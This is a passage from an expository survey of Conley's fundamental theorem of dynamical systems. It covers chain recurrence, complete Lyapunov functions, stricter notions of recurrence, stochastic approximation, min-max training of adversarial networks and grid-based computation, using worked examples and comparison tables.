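A small example shows what the code records. Let x be a number between −1 and 1 that changes at the rate

x′ = x − x³

The rate is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Between 0 and 1 it is positive, so x moves up to 1, and between −1 and 0 it is negative, so x moves down to −1. The three fixed points are the only chain recurrent states, and each is a separate component.

Apart from the empty set and the whole interval, which don't separate any states, there are three attractors: {1}, {−1} and {−1, 1}. Their dual repellers are, in the same order, the interval from −1 to 0, the interval from 0 to 1, and the single point 0. The state 1 lies in the first and third attractors but in the dual repeller of the second, so its code is 0.010 in base 3, which is 1/9. The state −1 has the code 0.100, or 1/3. The state 0 lies in all three dual repellers, so its code is 0.111, which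 is 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 = 13/27. From its value at 0, u falls smoothly to 1/9 at x = 1 and to 1/3 at x = −1. It is about 0.20 at x = 0.5 and about 0.37 at x = −0.5.

The function thus has a lower value at 1 than at −1, as if 1 were the better place to end up. But this depends entirely on the order of the list:

| Order of the attractors | Value at −1 | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {−1}, {−1, 1} | 1/3 | 13/27 | 1/9 |
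| {−1}, {1}, {−1, 1} | 1/9 | 13/27 | 1/3 |
| {−1, 1}, {1}, {−1} | 1/9 | 13/27 | 1/27 |

The flow is symmetric, since replacing x by −x leaves the equation unchanged. The two ends have different values because the definition requires different values on different components. The function x⁴/4 − x²/2 would be a more natural choice, because x always moves down its slope at a speed equal to the steepness. But it takes the same value, −1/4, at both ends, so it is not a complete Lyapunov function.

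The flow determines some of the order. Chains lead from 0 to both ends and not back, so every complete Lyapunov function is higher at 0 than at 1 or −1. Bernardi and colleagues explain dual repellers with another example, which has three fixed points a, b and c on a circle. States on one side of c move to a, states on the other side move to b, and states just beyond a move on to b. The attractors are {b} and the arc from a to b. Listed in that order, they give c, a and b the values 4/9, 1/3 and 0. In the reverse order, the values are 4/9, 1/9 and 0. The ranking is the same in both cases because here chains lead from c to a and from a to b.

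Norton states that a system usually has many complete Lyapunov functions, which can put its components in different orders but all respect the order that the dynamics imposes. If no chain runs between two components in either direction, the functions can put them in either order. Anyone who reads the function as a measure of what a process is aiming at can therefore conclude that x leaves 0 for one of the ends, but not that it prefers one end to the other. The function also stops falling at 0, as it does at the ends, so the simplest form of the goal criterion counts 0 as part of the goal, although every state near it moves away.

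### The name

Mathematicians called the theorem fundamental before Norton did. In 1988 McGehee wrote of "the fundamental theorem" that any flow on a compact metric space decomposes in this way, and Moeckel called it "a fundamental theorem". Norton put the name in a title and argued for it. The field's basic question, which goes back to Henri Poincaré, is what eventually happens to each state and how these outcomes fit together. Conley's answer is that each state either is chain recurrent or moves downhill on his function.

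Norton also compares Conley's theorem with the older fundamental theorems. In arithmetic, every whole number above 1 factors uniquely into primes, and in algebra, every polynomial splits into linear factors. Norton argues that the state space likewise splits uniquely into a recurrent part and a gradient-like part. The fundamental theorem of calculus instead connects two branches of its subject, the study of derivatives and the study of integrals. Norton finds a parallel in a 1987 review by John Franks, who called Conley's decomposition "the correct framework, at the coarsest level" for studying dynamical systems. One can first study purely gradient-like systems, then recurrent ones, and then how the two fit together. Norton also responds to the objection that the theorem is an empty either-or.

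The comparison with arithmetic is generous, because primes are the simplest parts of a number, whereas a chain component can be as complicated as the whole system, and in the first circle map it is the whole system. Lewis (2025), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems*, accepts the name but grants that chain recurrent dynamics "can be extremely complicated". He argues more modestly that the theorem gives mathematicians a reason to stop at chain recurrence. They have defined broader and broader kinds of recurrence, starting with fixed points, and the series might seem endless, but Conley's function decreases along every orbit outside the chain recurrent set. Uniqueness is also more limited than the comparison suggests, since the theorem determines the two parts of the space but not the function, as the equation x′ = x − x³ shows.

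### Maps and spaces that are not compact

Conley worked with flows on compact spaces. Razvan credits Franks with the extension to homeomorphisms, which are continuous maps with a continuous inverse. Norton treats all continuous maps, including those that cannot be reversed because they send several states to the same place. For those maps, the dual repeller is no longer an attractor of a reversed system, but one can still define it as everything outside the attractor's basin, and most of the proof still works.

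Spaces that are not compact cause more trouble, because there chain recurrence can depend on how one measures distance. Lewis gives an example on the upper half of the plane, where every point moves to the right at speed 1 and keeps its height. With ordinary distance no point is chain recurrent, since a jump much shorter than T cannot undo a drift of at least T. With hyperbolic distance the same sequences of points converge, but lengths are divided by the height above the bottom edge, so a short hyperbolic jump from high up covers a long ordinary distance. A chain can climb by small jumps until each jump to the left is longer than the drift to the right, go back as far as needed, and come down again. Every point is therefore chain recurrent under hyperbolic distance. The flow and its attractors are the same in both cases, so the formula that ties chain recurrence to attractors cannot hold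 for both distances.

Mike Hurley solved this problem in the early 1990s by replacing the fixed number ε with a positive continuous function of the state, so that the permitted jump can shrink as fast as necessary in distant parts of the space. This changes nothing on a compact space, because such a function has a smallest value there. By 1998 he had proved that complete Lyapunov functions exist for continuous maps on any separable metric space, meaning one with a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point.

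The step from maps back to flows took longer. Mauro Patrão published a proof in 2011, but Lewis found several errors in it and published a corrected proof in 2025. The corrected proof takes a complete Lyapunov function for the map that advances the flow by one unit of time, and averages that function along the trajectory over one unit of time.

Without compactness, however, there may be no states where a complete Lyapunov function stops decreasing. Suppose every point on the number line moves to the right at speed 1. No point is chain recurrent, and −arctan x is a complete Lyapunov function that decreases forever along every trajectory. Under the goal criterion, this process is always descending but has no goal to reach.

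## Systems in which everything recurs, and stricter definitions of recurrence, 1964 to 2026

The complete Lyapunov function that Conley's theorem provides is constant if the space is connected and every state is chain recurrent. In some such systems, every continuous function that never rises along trajectories is constant along them. In others, a simple function falls wherever anything moves, but the small jumps allowed by the definition of chain recurrence can undo the fall, so every state is still chain recurrent.

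### Volume and recurrence

Some flows preserve the volume of every region of states. On a compact, connected space with finite total volume, such a flow is chain recurrent everywhere. Franks proves this for maps, assuming that every open region has positive volume.

Take a state x and a region U around it, small enough that U and its image f(U) are each less than ε across. The regions U, f(U), f(f(U)) and so on all have the same volume. If no two of them overlapped, their total volume would be infinite, so two of them must overlap. Running the map backwards from the overlap shows that some later image of U overlaps U itself. U therefore contains a state z that returns to U after some number of steps. This gives a chain that goes from x to f(x), jumps to the nearby state f(z), follows the trajectory of z back into U and jumps to x. Both jumps are smaller than ε, so x is chain recurrent.

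Two states belong to the same group if ε-chains lead from each to the other. Each group is an open set, because a state very close to a member can use the member's chains with slightly different jumps. The groups do not overlap, and a connected space cannot be split into two or more open sets, so there is only one group. Since this holds for every ε, the whole space is a single chain component, and the complete Lyapunov function is constant.

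*Chain recurrence, semiflows, and gradients* proves that a flow has the same chain recurrent set as the map that advances it by one unit of time, so the result carries over to flows. The result requires the total volume to be finite. Steady drift along the number line, for example, preserves length, but no point returns to where it started.

The frictionless pendulum meets all these conditions. Its state moves according to

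θ′ = v  and  v′ = −(g/L) sin θ

The area of a small patch of states grows at a relative rate equal to how fast θ′ increases with θ plus how fast v′ increases with v. Both terms are zero, because θ′ depends only on v and v′ only on θ, so the flow preserves area. With an upper limit on the energy, the state space is compact and connected and has a finite area. Every state is therefore chain recurrent, and showing this doesn't require computing any orbits. Friction adds the term −(b/m)v to v′. Every patch then shrinks at the relative rate b/m, so the argument no longer applies, and some states are not chain recurrent.

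The energy of the frictionless pendulum never increases, but it is not a complete Lyapunov function. Hafstein and Suhr, in *Smooth complete Lyapunov functions for ODEs*, explain why using a system whose state circles the origin of the plane, as a pendulum's does when its swings are small. The squared distance from the origin corresponds to the energy. It differs from circle to circle, but all the circles belong to one chain component, because a chain can spiral outwards or inwards by jumping a little on every turn. Conley's definition requires a complete Lyapunov function to be constant on each chain component, so only constant functions meet it here. They contain less information than the energy, which indicates how widely the pendulum swings.

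No other continuous function gives such a flow a direction either. Suppose such a function never rose along any trajectory and fell along at least one. By continuity, it would fall throughout some small region, so its average over the whole space would fall too. But the flow preserves volume, which leaves the average unchanged. Under the goal criterion, the frictionless pendulum therefore has no goal, and neither does play in zero-sum games such as Matching Pennies, where everything also recurs.

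### Conley's square

Conley gives an example of the opposite kind in his 1972 report. The state is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and it moves according to

x′ = 0  and  y′ = −xy(1 − x)(1 − y)

Every point on the boundary of the square is fixed, because one of the four factors is zero there. Everywhere else y′ is negative and the state moves straight down. The flow therefore has a clear direction, with the height y strictly decreasing along every trajectory that moves.

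Yet every state in the square is chain recurrent. A chain that starts in the middle follows the flow down until it is close to the bottom edge, then jumps onto the edge. The points there are fixed, so the chain can move sideways by small jumps until it reaches a corner. It moves the same way up the side and along the top edge to a point above its starting state, then jumps down off the edge, and the flow carries it back to where it began. If each jump must be shorter than 0.01, the trip along the edges takes about 200 jumps, and a smaller limit only increases that number.

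A complete Lyapunov function for the square is therefore constant, even though the height is an obvious candidate. The height fails because it takes every value from 0 to 1 on the fixed points, so a chain can climb from any level to any higher one without moving against the flow. This cannot happen if some function decreases along every trajectory that moves and its values on the fixed points contain no interval. As with Conley's function, chains with small enough jumps then cannot climb back past a level that contains no fixed point, so only the fixed points are chain recurrent.

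This explains why, in *Novikov-Morse theory for dynamical systems*, a gradient-like flow with finitely many fixed points is also strongly gradient-like. A flow is gradient-like if some continuous function strictly decreases along every trajectory that moves, and strongly gradient-like if, in addition, every connected component of its chain recurrent set is a single point. An example like the square therefore needs infinitely many fixed points. Norton points out that a system can be both gradient-like and chain recurrent everywhere. Even under steepest descent on a function, some moving states can be chain recurrent, and *Chain recurrence, semiflows, and gradients* gives an example in three dimensions.

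Conley did not regard the square as a defect in his theory. He was interested in filtrations, nested series of closed regions that the flow carries into their own interiors. Such a region can have no fixed points on its edge, so it must contain all of the square's boundary or none of it. Every vertical line runs from boundary to boundary, so the only such regions are the whole square and the empty set. Conley granted that the square is "gradient" in one sense, but reserved "gradient flow" for flows whose chain recurrent set has no connected piece larger than a point.

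### How many fixed points a falling function needs

Bernardi and colleagues consider a flow on a circle that fixes every point of one arc and moves all other states clockwise. A chain can cross the fixed arc by small jumps, so every state is chain recurrent. But some function still falls strictly on all the moving states. It drops from 1 to 0 clockwise along the arc where states move, and it can rise back to 1 along the fixed arc because no state moves there.

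If the fixed points are isolated, as in the first of Norton's two circle maps, no continuous function can decrease along every moving trajectory. Such a function would decrease all the way round the circle, so it could return to its starting value only by jumping at one or more of the fixed points.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a flow that fixes a countably infinite set of points and moves all others clockwise, and they state that every continuous Lyapunov function for it is constant along every trajectory. A function that decreased along a trajectory would have to rise back through an interval of values, and it could rise through each value only at a fixed point. It would therefore need a different fixed point for each value, but an interval contains uncountably many values.

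### Auslander's generalized recurrence

In 1964, before Conley's report, Joseph Auslander defined recurrence using Lyapunov functions, which never increase along trajectories. A state is generalized recurrent if every continuous Lyapunov function is constant along its trajectory. In Conley's square, the generalized recurrent states are the boundary points, and in the circle with a fixed arc, they are the points of the arc. If a flow preserves a finite volume, every state is generalized recurrent.

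By definition, each moving state outside Auslander's set has some Lyapunov function that falls there. Conley's report includes a proof that a single Lyapunov function can fall strictly at every state outside the set. Such functions are dense in the space of all Lyapunov functions for the flow, so an arbitrarily small change can turn any Lyapunov function into one of them. No Lyapunov function can fall at a state inside the set, so Auslander's set is the right one, and Conley's is too large, for a criterion based only on where some function falls.

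The definition is weak as an explanation because it picks out the states where no function falls without identifying what about the flow prevents the fall. Auslander met this objection by also describing the set in terms of prolongations, which extend trajectories without reference to functions. According to *$\varepsilon$-chains for continuous-time semiflows* (De Leo and Yorke, 2026), Conley introduced his chains as a simplified version of prolongations. This simplification admits the extra recurrent states in the square.

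### Limiting the total of the jumps

In 1978 Robert Easton proposed a stricter kind of chain. A state is strong chain recurrent if, for every ε, there is a chain from the state back to itself with jumps that add up to less than ε. In the story of Alice and Bob, the limit of ε now applies to the total of Bob's jumps over the whole simulation instead of to the jump at each step.

This limit on the total size of the jumps rules out chains that go around Conley's square. A state that starts at the centre, at height 0.5, falls to about 0.438 in one unit of time. The flow never increases height, so any chain that returns to the centre must regain this height by jumps. If each stretch of flow lasts at least one unit of time, the jumps add up to at least 0.062, however small each one is. Only the boundary points are strong chain recurrent. On the circle with a fixed arc, a chain likewise has to cover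 the length of the arc by jumps, so only the points of the arc are strong chain recurrent.

Limiting the total error matters far more than how the errors are spread over time. De Leo and Yorke replace Conley's separate jumps with a path that may drift from the flow continuously, as long as it strays less than ε over any interval of one time unit or less. Adding a small control term to a differential equation can produce such a path. On a compact space, this definition gives the same chain recurrent set as Conley's.

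In 2015, Albert Fathi and Pierre Pageault proved a counterpart of Conley's theorem for Easton's strong chain recurrence. They showed that every homeomorphism of a compact metric space has a Lyapunov function whose neutral set, the set of states at which the function does not fall, is exactly the strong chain recurrent set. The function is also Lipschitz, meaning its values at two states never differ by more than a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Bernardi and colleagues present the theorem with its proof.

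The proof starts by adding up the sizes of the jumps in each chain, and it does not use attractors. Let c(x, y) be the infimum of these totals over all chains from x to y, meaning the largest number that none of them falls below. Following the map requires no jump, so c(x, f(x)) = 0. A state x is strong chain recurrent if and only if c(x, x) = 0.

Now fix the starting point x and let y vary. Once a chain has reached y, it can go on to f(y) at no extra cost, so c(x, f(y)) is never greater than c(x, y). The cost of being reached from x is therefore a Lyapunov function. If x is not strong chain recurrent, this function falls at x itself, from the positive number c(x, x) to c(x, f(x)) = 0. To get one function that falls at all such states, take a sequence x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on that comes arbitrarily close to every state, and add up the costs:

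u(y) = c(x₁, y)/3 + c(x₂, y)/9 + c(x₃, y)/27 + …

No term of u ever rises, and if y is not strong chain recurrent, some xₙ is close enough to y that its term also falls at y. Moving y changes each cost by at most the distance moved. Since the weights add up to ½, u changes by at most half that distance.

A little later, in 2019, Bernardi and Florio proved the corresponding theorem for flows that do not separate nearby states too abruptly. Bernardi, Florio and Wiseman (2020), in *A Conley-type Lyapunov function for the strong chain recurrent set*, then covered every continuous flow on a compact metric space, though their Lyapunov function need not be Lipschitz. They returned to Conley's method and replaced attractors with a wider class of "strongly stable" sets. States near such a set stay near it but need not approach it. The part of the fixed arc where trajectories arrive is an example,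 because the fixed points just beyond it do not move.

### One flow, two answers

Strong chain recurrence has the drawback of depending on the choice of metric, even on a compact space, where chain recurrence does not. *The generalized recurrent set and strong chain recurrence* (2015) shows this with a flow on a circle that fixes every point of a Cantor set and moves all other points clockwise.

Suppose that the fixed points form the usual middle-third Cantor set. After ten rounds of removal, 1,024 pieces remain, with a total length of (⅔)¹⁰, or about 0.017. A chain can follow the flow across the gaps and jump only across the pieces. The total length of the pieces approaches zero with more rounds, so every point on the circle is strong chain recurrent.

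One can also build a Cantor set by removing less. The first step removes an interval of length ¼ from the middle, the second removes one of length 1/16 from each of the two remaining pieces, the third removes one of length 1/64 from each of the four, and so on. The removed intervals have a total length of ½, so the remaining fixed points do too. A chain has to cover this length by jumps, so now only the fixed points are strong chain recurrent. But a continuous stretching of the circle turns either Cantor set into the other, so the two cases can be the same flow measured with two different distances.

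The strong chain recurrent set depends on how distance is measured, which is a problem if the set is supposed to settle whether a process has a goal. Changing from metres to feet makes no difference, because it multiplies all distances by the same number, but an uneven change of scale can make a system that had a direction count as having none. One solution is to count a state as recurrent only if it is strong chain recurrent for every distance that gives the same notion of nearness. Fathi and Pageault proved that Easton's definition, with this requirement added, gives exactly Auslander's set.

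On the circle with a Cantor set of fixed points, Auslander's set contains only the fixed points, whichever distance one uses, because a continuous function can rise on the Cantor set, even if the set has zero length, and fall strictly everywhere else. When the length is zero, such a function is too steep to be Lipschitz, so the theorem of Fathi and Pageault does not produce it.

*Generalized Recurrence and the Nonwandering Set for Products* (2016) puts the notions in order: every generalized recurrent state is strong chain recurrent, and every strong chain recurrent state is chain recurrent. The examples compare as follows:

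| System | Chain recurrent | Strong chain recurrent | Generalized recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with friction | two fixed points | two fixed points | two fixed points |
| Pendulum without friction | all states | all states | all states |
| Conley's square | all states | the boundary | the boundary |
| Circle with a fixed arc | all states | the arc | the arc |
| Circle with a fixed Cantor set | all states | all states or the Cantor set, depending on the distance | the Cantor set |

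The larger set, the chain recurrent set, has the advantage that it never grows suddenly when the flow changes slightly. The strong chain recurrent set can, and Bernardi and colleagues call this an explosion. They note that on the circle with a fixed arc, an arbitrarily small change to the flow can make the fixed points drift slowly clockwise. Every trajectory then keeps going around the circle, so the strong chain recurrent set grows from the arc to the whole circle. A function that decreases along trajectories outside the chain recurrent set therefore indicates a direction that survives small errors in the description of the system, while one that decreases only outside the strong chain recurrent set may indicate a direction that such errors would remove.

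### An epidemic without new susceptibles

Bernardi and colleagues apply the two notions to a model of an infectious disease. The model divides the population into people who are susceptible, infected, immune, or losing their immunity. Those in the last group may become susceptible again or regain immunity through contact with an infected person. Infection and recovery are fast, while births, deaths and the loss of immunity are slow. A number ϵ sets the speed of the slow processes relative to the fast ones.

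When ϵ is zero, the slow processes stop. Write S and I for the shares of the population that are susceptible and infected, β for the rate of infection and γ for the rate of recovery. Then

S′ = −βSI  and  I′ = I(βS − γ)

Every state without infection is now a fixed point. If S is above γ/β, a few infected people start an epidemic, which grows until S drops to γ/β and then dies out. The quantity S + I − (γ/β) ln S stays constant, which determines where the epidemic ends. If γ/β is ½ and 90% of people are susceptible at the start, about 24% are still susceptible at the end.

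All the states along such an epidemic are chain recurrent. Once the infection is gone, a chain can raise the susceptible share from 24% to 90% by tiny jumps through infection-free states, then bring back a few infected people with one last small jump. But these jumps add up to at least 0.66. The epidemic states are not strong chain recurrent, and the function S + I falls along all of them, at the rate γI, as people recover.

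When ϵ is zero, the strong notion gives the more natural answer, since an epidemic in this model happens once and never returns. But for small positive ϵ and suitable values of the other parameters, the model has a stable periodic orbit, in which epidemics recur forever. The slow processes replenish the susceptible population between outbreaks, as the chain's tiny jumps did. Chain recurrence in the simplified model was a hint of this cycle, whereas someone relying on S + I might have expected the disease to die out. With ϵ positive, the two recurrent sets are the same, consisting of the periodic orbit and two fixed points, one with the disease and one without it.

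### Typical systems

Whether the frictionless pendulum is an exception or the rule depends on what "typical" means. In topology, a property is typical, or generic, if it holds on a residual set, which is a set that contains a countable intersection of dense open sets. Akin, Hurley and Kennedy (2003) use this definition in *Dynamics of Topologically Generic Homeomorphisms* to study the homeomorphisms of a compact space. Two maps count as close if both send each state to nearly the same place.

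*The topology of attractors* (2010) proves that the chain recurrent set of a typical homeomorphism is nowhere dense, for a large class of spaces that includes all compact manifolds of dimension two or more. (A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary space close up, as the surface of a ball does.) For such a homeomorphism, every region of states, however small, contains a smaller region with no chain recurrent states, and Conley's function falls there.

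Poincaré's recurrence theorem states that under a map that preserves a finite volume, almost every state in a region returns to that region infinitely often. *On the homeomorphisms which satisfy the Poincaré recurrence theorem* (Ho, 1976) had already shown that on many manifolds, including the sphere, the homeomorphisms with this property form a nowhere dense set. The pendulum's behaviour is unusual in this sense.

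But *The topology of attractors* also proves that a typical homeomorphism has infinitely many attractors and that each contains a smaller one. If attractors are goals, every goal of such a system contains a smaller goal. Hurley (1996), in *On proofs of the $C^0$ general density theorem*, shows that on a compact manifold, periodic points typically come arbitrarily close to every chain recurrent state. In three or more dimensions, almost every trajectory of a typical homeomorphism approaches a Cantor set and keeps moving among its points, according to *Limit Sets of Typical Homeomorphisms* (2012). For continuous maps that need not be reversible, Krupski, Omiljanowski and Ungeheuer (2013), in *Chain recurrent sets of generic mappings on compact spaces*, prove that on polyhedra the whole chain recurrent set is typically a Cantor set. This result cannot hold in the same form for flows, because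 a periodic orbit of a flow is a loop of recurrent states.

The answer changes if two maps count as close only when their first derivatives, which describe how they stretch and turn small regions, are also close. Christian Bonatti and Sylvain Crovisier used this definition of closeness for diffeomorphisms, which are smooth maps with a smooth inverse. They proved in 2004 that for a typical diffeomorphism of a compact manifold, periodic points come arbitrarily close to every chain recurrent state, so the jumps in Conley's definition add no states beyond the periodic points and their limits.

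But their theorem does not make the chain recurrent set small, and no theorem could do so for all typical diffeomorphisms. Arnold's cat map sends a point (x, y) of the torus, the surface of a ring, to (2x + y, x + y), keeping only the fractional part of each coordinate. Bernardi and colleagues note that its periodic points are those with rational coordinates, so they are dense and every state recurs, even in Auslander's sense. Dmitri Anosov had proved in the 1960s that every diffeomorphism close enough to such a map, derivatives included, behaves the same way after a continuous change of coordinates. Everything therefore recurs in an open set of smooth systems. This result does not extend to homeomorphisms, because one can create a tiny attractor around a fixed point while moving every state very little, although the derivatives there change a great deal.

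A "typical" property can also have probability zero. For example, we can put an interval around every fraction on the number line so that the lengths add up to at most 1, then repeat this with totals of at most ½, ¼, and so on. The points covered every time form a residual set of total length zero. So the theorems about typical maps do not give the probability that a system found in nature has a small chain recurrent set. Physicists use volume-preserving equations because friction is often negligible, however rare volume-preserving maps are among all homeomorphisms.

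Where a complete Lyapunov function falls, the flow does not determine how fast. *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative* (Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr, 2022) shows this for flows that come from smooth differential equations. For any compact set outside the chain recurrent set, and any smooth negative rate of change chosen on it, some complete Lyapunov function falls at exactly that rate there. In the example x′ = x − x³, one such function falls at the same rate everywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, and another falls a hundred times faster at 0.2 than at 0.8. The rate of fall therefore cannot measure how strongly a process is drawn towards its end state.

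## Recurrence under noise and at finite precision, 1996 to 2026

A learning algorithm makes small jumps like those in Conley's definition. It moves in steps, usually estimated from a sample of data, so it follows a flow only approximately. In the 1990s Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch proved that chains describe where such an algorithm can end up if its steps shrink in the right way. Computers also approximate flows, by dividing the state space into cells of a fixed size, and some of the distinctions in Conley's theorem disappear at that size.

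### Noisy steps that follow a flow

An urn holds red and blue balls, and at each step someone adds one more. The new ball is red with probability f(x), where x is the share of red balls already in the urn. If the urn holds n balls, the share changes on average by (f(x) − x)/(n + 1), so it roughly follows the flow dx/dt = f(x) − x in steps that shrink as the urn fills. Economists have used such urns to model competing technologies. When a player in a repeated game responds to the average of all past observations, that average also moves in shrinking steps, because the nth observation shifts it by only about a fraction 1/n.

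Benaïm and Hirsch (1996), in *Asymptotic pseudotrajectories and chain recurrent flows, with applications*, treat both as cases of one rule:

Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ + γₖ₊₁ (g(Xₖ) + Uₖ₊₁)

Here Xₖ is the state after k steps, γₖ₊₁ is the size of the next step, g(x) is the direction in which the flow dx/dt = g(x) moves, and Uₖ₊₁ is noise. The theorem needs four conditions:

1. The step sizes add up to infinity, but their sum becomes finite if one raises each of them to some power greater than 1.
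2. The noise stays within fixed bounds, and its average is zero given everything that has happened so far.
3. The states stay within a bounded region.
4. The function g is Lipschitz.

Steps of size 1/k meet the condition on step sizes, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … is infinite while the sum of the squares is finite. If the steps had a finite sum, the algorithm could come to a stop anywhere. If they did not shrink, the noise would never average out.

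Under these conditions, the limit set of the algorithm is, with probability one, compact, connected and internally chain transitive. A compact set is internally chain transitive if the flow maps it onto itself and if, for every ε and T, an (ε, T)-chain within the set leads from any state in it to any other. Equivalently, the flow inside the set has no attractor smaller than the whole set.

Benaïm's *A Dynamical System Approach to Stochastic Approximations* (1996) considers a flow on a circle that has two fixed points and moves all other states anticlockwise, like Norton's first circle map. Every state is chain recurrent. But the half-circle from one fixed point to the other is not internally chain transitive, because chains must stay inside the set and the way back leads through the other half. Only the whole circle and each fixed point on its own are internally chain transitive, so an algorithm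 that follows this flow must either settle at a fixed point or keep going round.

### Why noise turns into chains

To compare the algorithm with the flow, let a clock advance by γₖ at step k. Over a fixed length of time on this clock, the noise terms largely cancel because their average is zero. Suppose the steps have size 1/k and the noise has variance 1. A unit of time that begins at step 10,000 lasts about 17,000 steps, and its noise adds up to about 0.008. If it begins at step 1,000,000, the noise adds up to about 0.0008. The algorithm's path thus follows the flow more and more closely over any fixed length of time.

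For any two states x and y in the limit set, the path comes close to x and later close to y, and it does so at arbitrarily late times. We can cut the path between the two visits into pieces that each last at least time T. The flow from the start of one piece ends very near the start of the next, so small jumps join the pieces into a chain from x to y. At late times the whole path is close to the limit set, so a slight adjustment places the chain inside it.

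Each jump in this argument becomes small, but the total of the jumps may be infinite. Benaïm and Hirsch show what can then happen with an example from Ball, in which the state has polar coordinates r and θ:

r′ = −r(r − 1)²  and  θ′ = cos²θ + h(t)

Without the push h, every trajectory converges to a fixed point at the centre, or at the top or bottom of the circle r = 1. With h(t) = 1/(1 + t), which fades to zero, a state on the circle turns through at least ln(1 + t) radians by time t, so it completes its first turn by time 535 and keeps going round forever. Its limit set is the whole circle, which is not the limit set of any trajectory without the push. If the push fades exponentially instead, the state settles at a fixed point.

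Benaïm also proves that, conversely, for any connected, internally chain recurrent set, some sequence of fading errors makes the algorithm approach exactly that set. No narrower notion of recurrence would therefore cover every case that the theorem allows. Conley's square is connected and internally chain recurrent, so suitable errors can keep a state travelling all over it, even though its interior is not strong chain recurrent. Benaïm chooses the errors to suit the set and does not give a probability that random noise would have the same effect.

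### When a falling function is enough

Many learning algorithms have a function that decreases along every trajectory of the flow except those that stay at a fixed point. In stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, this function is the training loss. The limit set theorem then guarantees convergence if the set of values the function takes at the fixed points contains no interval.

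The reason is the same as for Conley's square. Under this condition, only the fixed points are chain recurrent. The limit set consists of chain recurrent states, so it contains only fixed points.

Benaïm and Hirsch state the result for isolated fixed points. The algorithm then converges to just one of them, because a connected set of isolated points is a single point. For gradient descent on a sufficiently smooth cost function, the condition on the values follows from Sard's theorem, by which the values at the critical points, where the gradient is zero, have total length zero.

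Without this condition the limit set can contain moving states, and the algorithm may never settle. Conley's square is again an example, since fading errors can lift the state along the edges as often as the flow brings it down. Ball's circle has only three fixed points, but it fails for a different reason, which is that no continuous function can decrease all the way round a circle. For the goal criterion, this means that a function may decrease along every exact trajectory without guaranteeing where a slightly noisy version of the process ends up.

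### Training one network against another

In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Training lowers a quantity Φ(x, y) by changing the parameters x of one network and raises it by changing the parameters y of the other. A solution is a Nash equilibrium between the two sides. In general no function falls along the resulting flow,

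x′ = −∂Φ/∂x  and  y′ = ∂Φ/∂y

The simplest case is Φ = xy, for which the flow circles the origin forever. Gradient descent/ascent, which steps along the flow, spirals outwards. With a fixed step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1.01. The extra-gradient method takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the original position. With the same step size, it multiplies the squared distance by 0.9901 and so converges to the origin, which is the solution. Such results made the extra-gradient method and its relatives seem to solve the problem of cycling.

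Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show that the cure depends on the special form of xy. They prove that, with suitably shrinking steps, gradient descent/ascent, the extra-gradient method, variants that update the two sides in turn, and a method that observes only the values of Φ all converge to internally chain transitive sets of the same flow. If the flow has an attractor and one of these algorithms starts near it, small enough steps make the probability of converging to it as close to 1 as one likes.

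Their main example adds a small term to xy:

Φ(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

The origin is still the only critical point. The added term changes x² + y² at the rate 2ε(y² − y⁴), which averages εr²(1 − ¾r²) on a circle of radius r. This average is positive for small r and negative for large r, so for small ε every trajectory except the origin approaches a loop of radius about 1.15. The loop contains no critical point, and all the algorithms above get trapped on it. The extra-gradient method still pulls inwards, but with step size γ it reduces the squared distance from the origin at a relative rate of only about γ per unit of time. Once γ has shrunk below ε, the outward push near the origin is stronger. A fixed step larger than ε would hold the method at the origin, although Hsieh and colleagues report that their runs with fixed steps also ended up around the loops.

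The origin is not a solution here, because Φ has a local minimum in y at that point and the side that wants to raise Φ would leave. The example thus has no solution for an algorithm to miss. A further example was meant to supply one:

Φ(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), with φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6

Its critical point, near (0.08, 0.4), is stable, but an unstable loop surrounds it and repels trajectories towards a second loop further out. The point is not a solution by the paper's own definition, although Hsieh and colleagues call it a desirable solution that the loop shields. With x at 0.08, moving y from 0.4 to 0.6 raises Φ by about 0.011, and moving it to 0.2 raises Φ by about 0.003.

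Both examples show that these algorithms can converge to sets without a critical point, which gradient descent on a smooth cost function does not do. In experiments, methods such as Adam, which adjust their step sizes as they go, also failed on both examples. Hsieh and colleagues left open whether such loops occur when people train large networks. They also cite concurrent work by Letcher, who constructed games in which every "reasonable" deterministic algorithm may fail to converge.

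### Systems that also switch

Goebel and Teel (2026), in *Chain transitivity in generalized hybrid dynamics*, extend the 1996 theorem to hybrid systems, which both flow and switch. In a thermostat, for example, the temperature changes continuously while the heater switches on and off. Goebel and Teel record time as a pair (t, j), where t is the time elapsed and j is the number of switches so far. Each piece of a chain must satisfy t + j ≥ τ for a chosen minimum τ.

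Closeness also needs a new definition. Two heaters that switch a second apart are in different states during that second, however similar their histories are. Goebel and Teel therefore compare the graphs of the two histories, as sets of times and states, instead of the states at each moment. Under suitable conditions on the step sizes and on the mean and variance of the noise, the limit set of every bounded simulation that runs forever is again internally chain transitive. This holds even if the noise affects the switches as well as the flow, and even if the system has no attractor that draws in every state.

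### Cells and arrows

To find chain recurrent states by computer, one can cover the state space with a grid of cells and draw an arrow from each cell to every cell that its image under the map touches. For a flow, the map advances the state by a fixed time. If rounding errors make the image uncertain, one also draws arrows to any other cells it might touch. Kalies, Mischaikow and VanderVorst developed this approach in a 2005 paper, and Ban and Kalies turned it into explicit algorithms in *A Computational Approach to Conley's Decomposition Theorem*.

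A path of arrows is a chain whose jumps are about the size of a cell. Cells that can all reach one another form a strongly connected component, and a standard algorithm finds these components in time proportional to the size of the graph. The Morse graph has one node for each component that contains at least one arrow, and its arrows show which components lead to which.

Ban and Kalies illustrate this with the map f(x) = 2.5x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 0.625, cut into five equal cells. The last column below follows from their formula, with distances measured from the middle of each cell:

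| Cell | States | Arrows lead to cells | Lyapunov function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.125 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 3, 4 | 0.563 |
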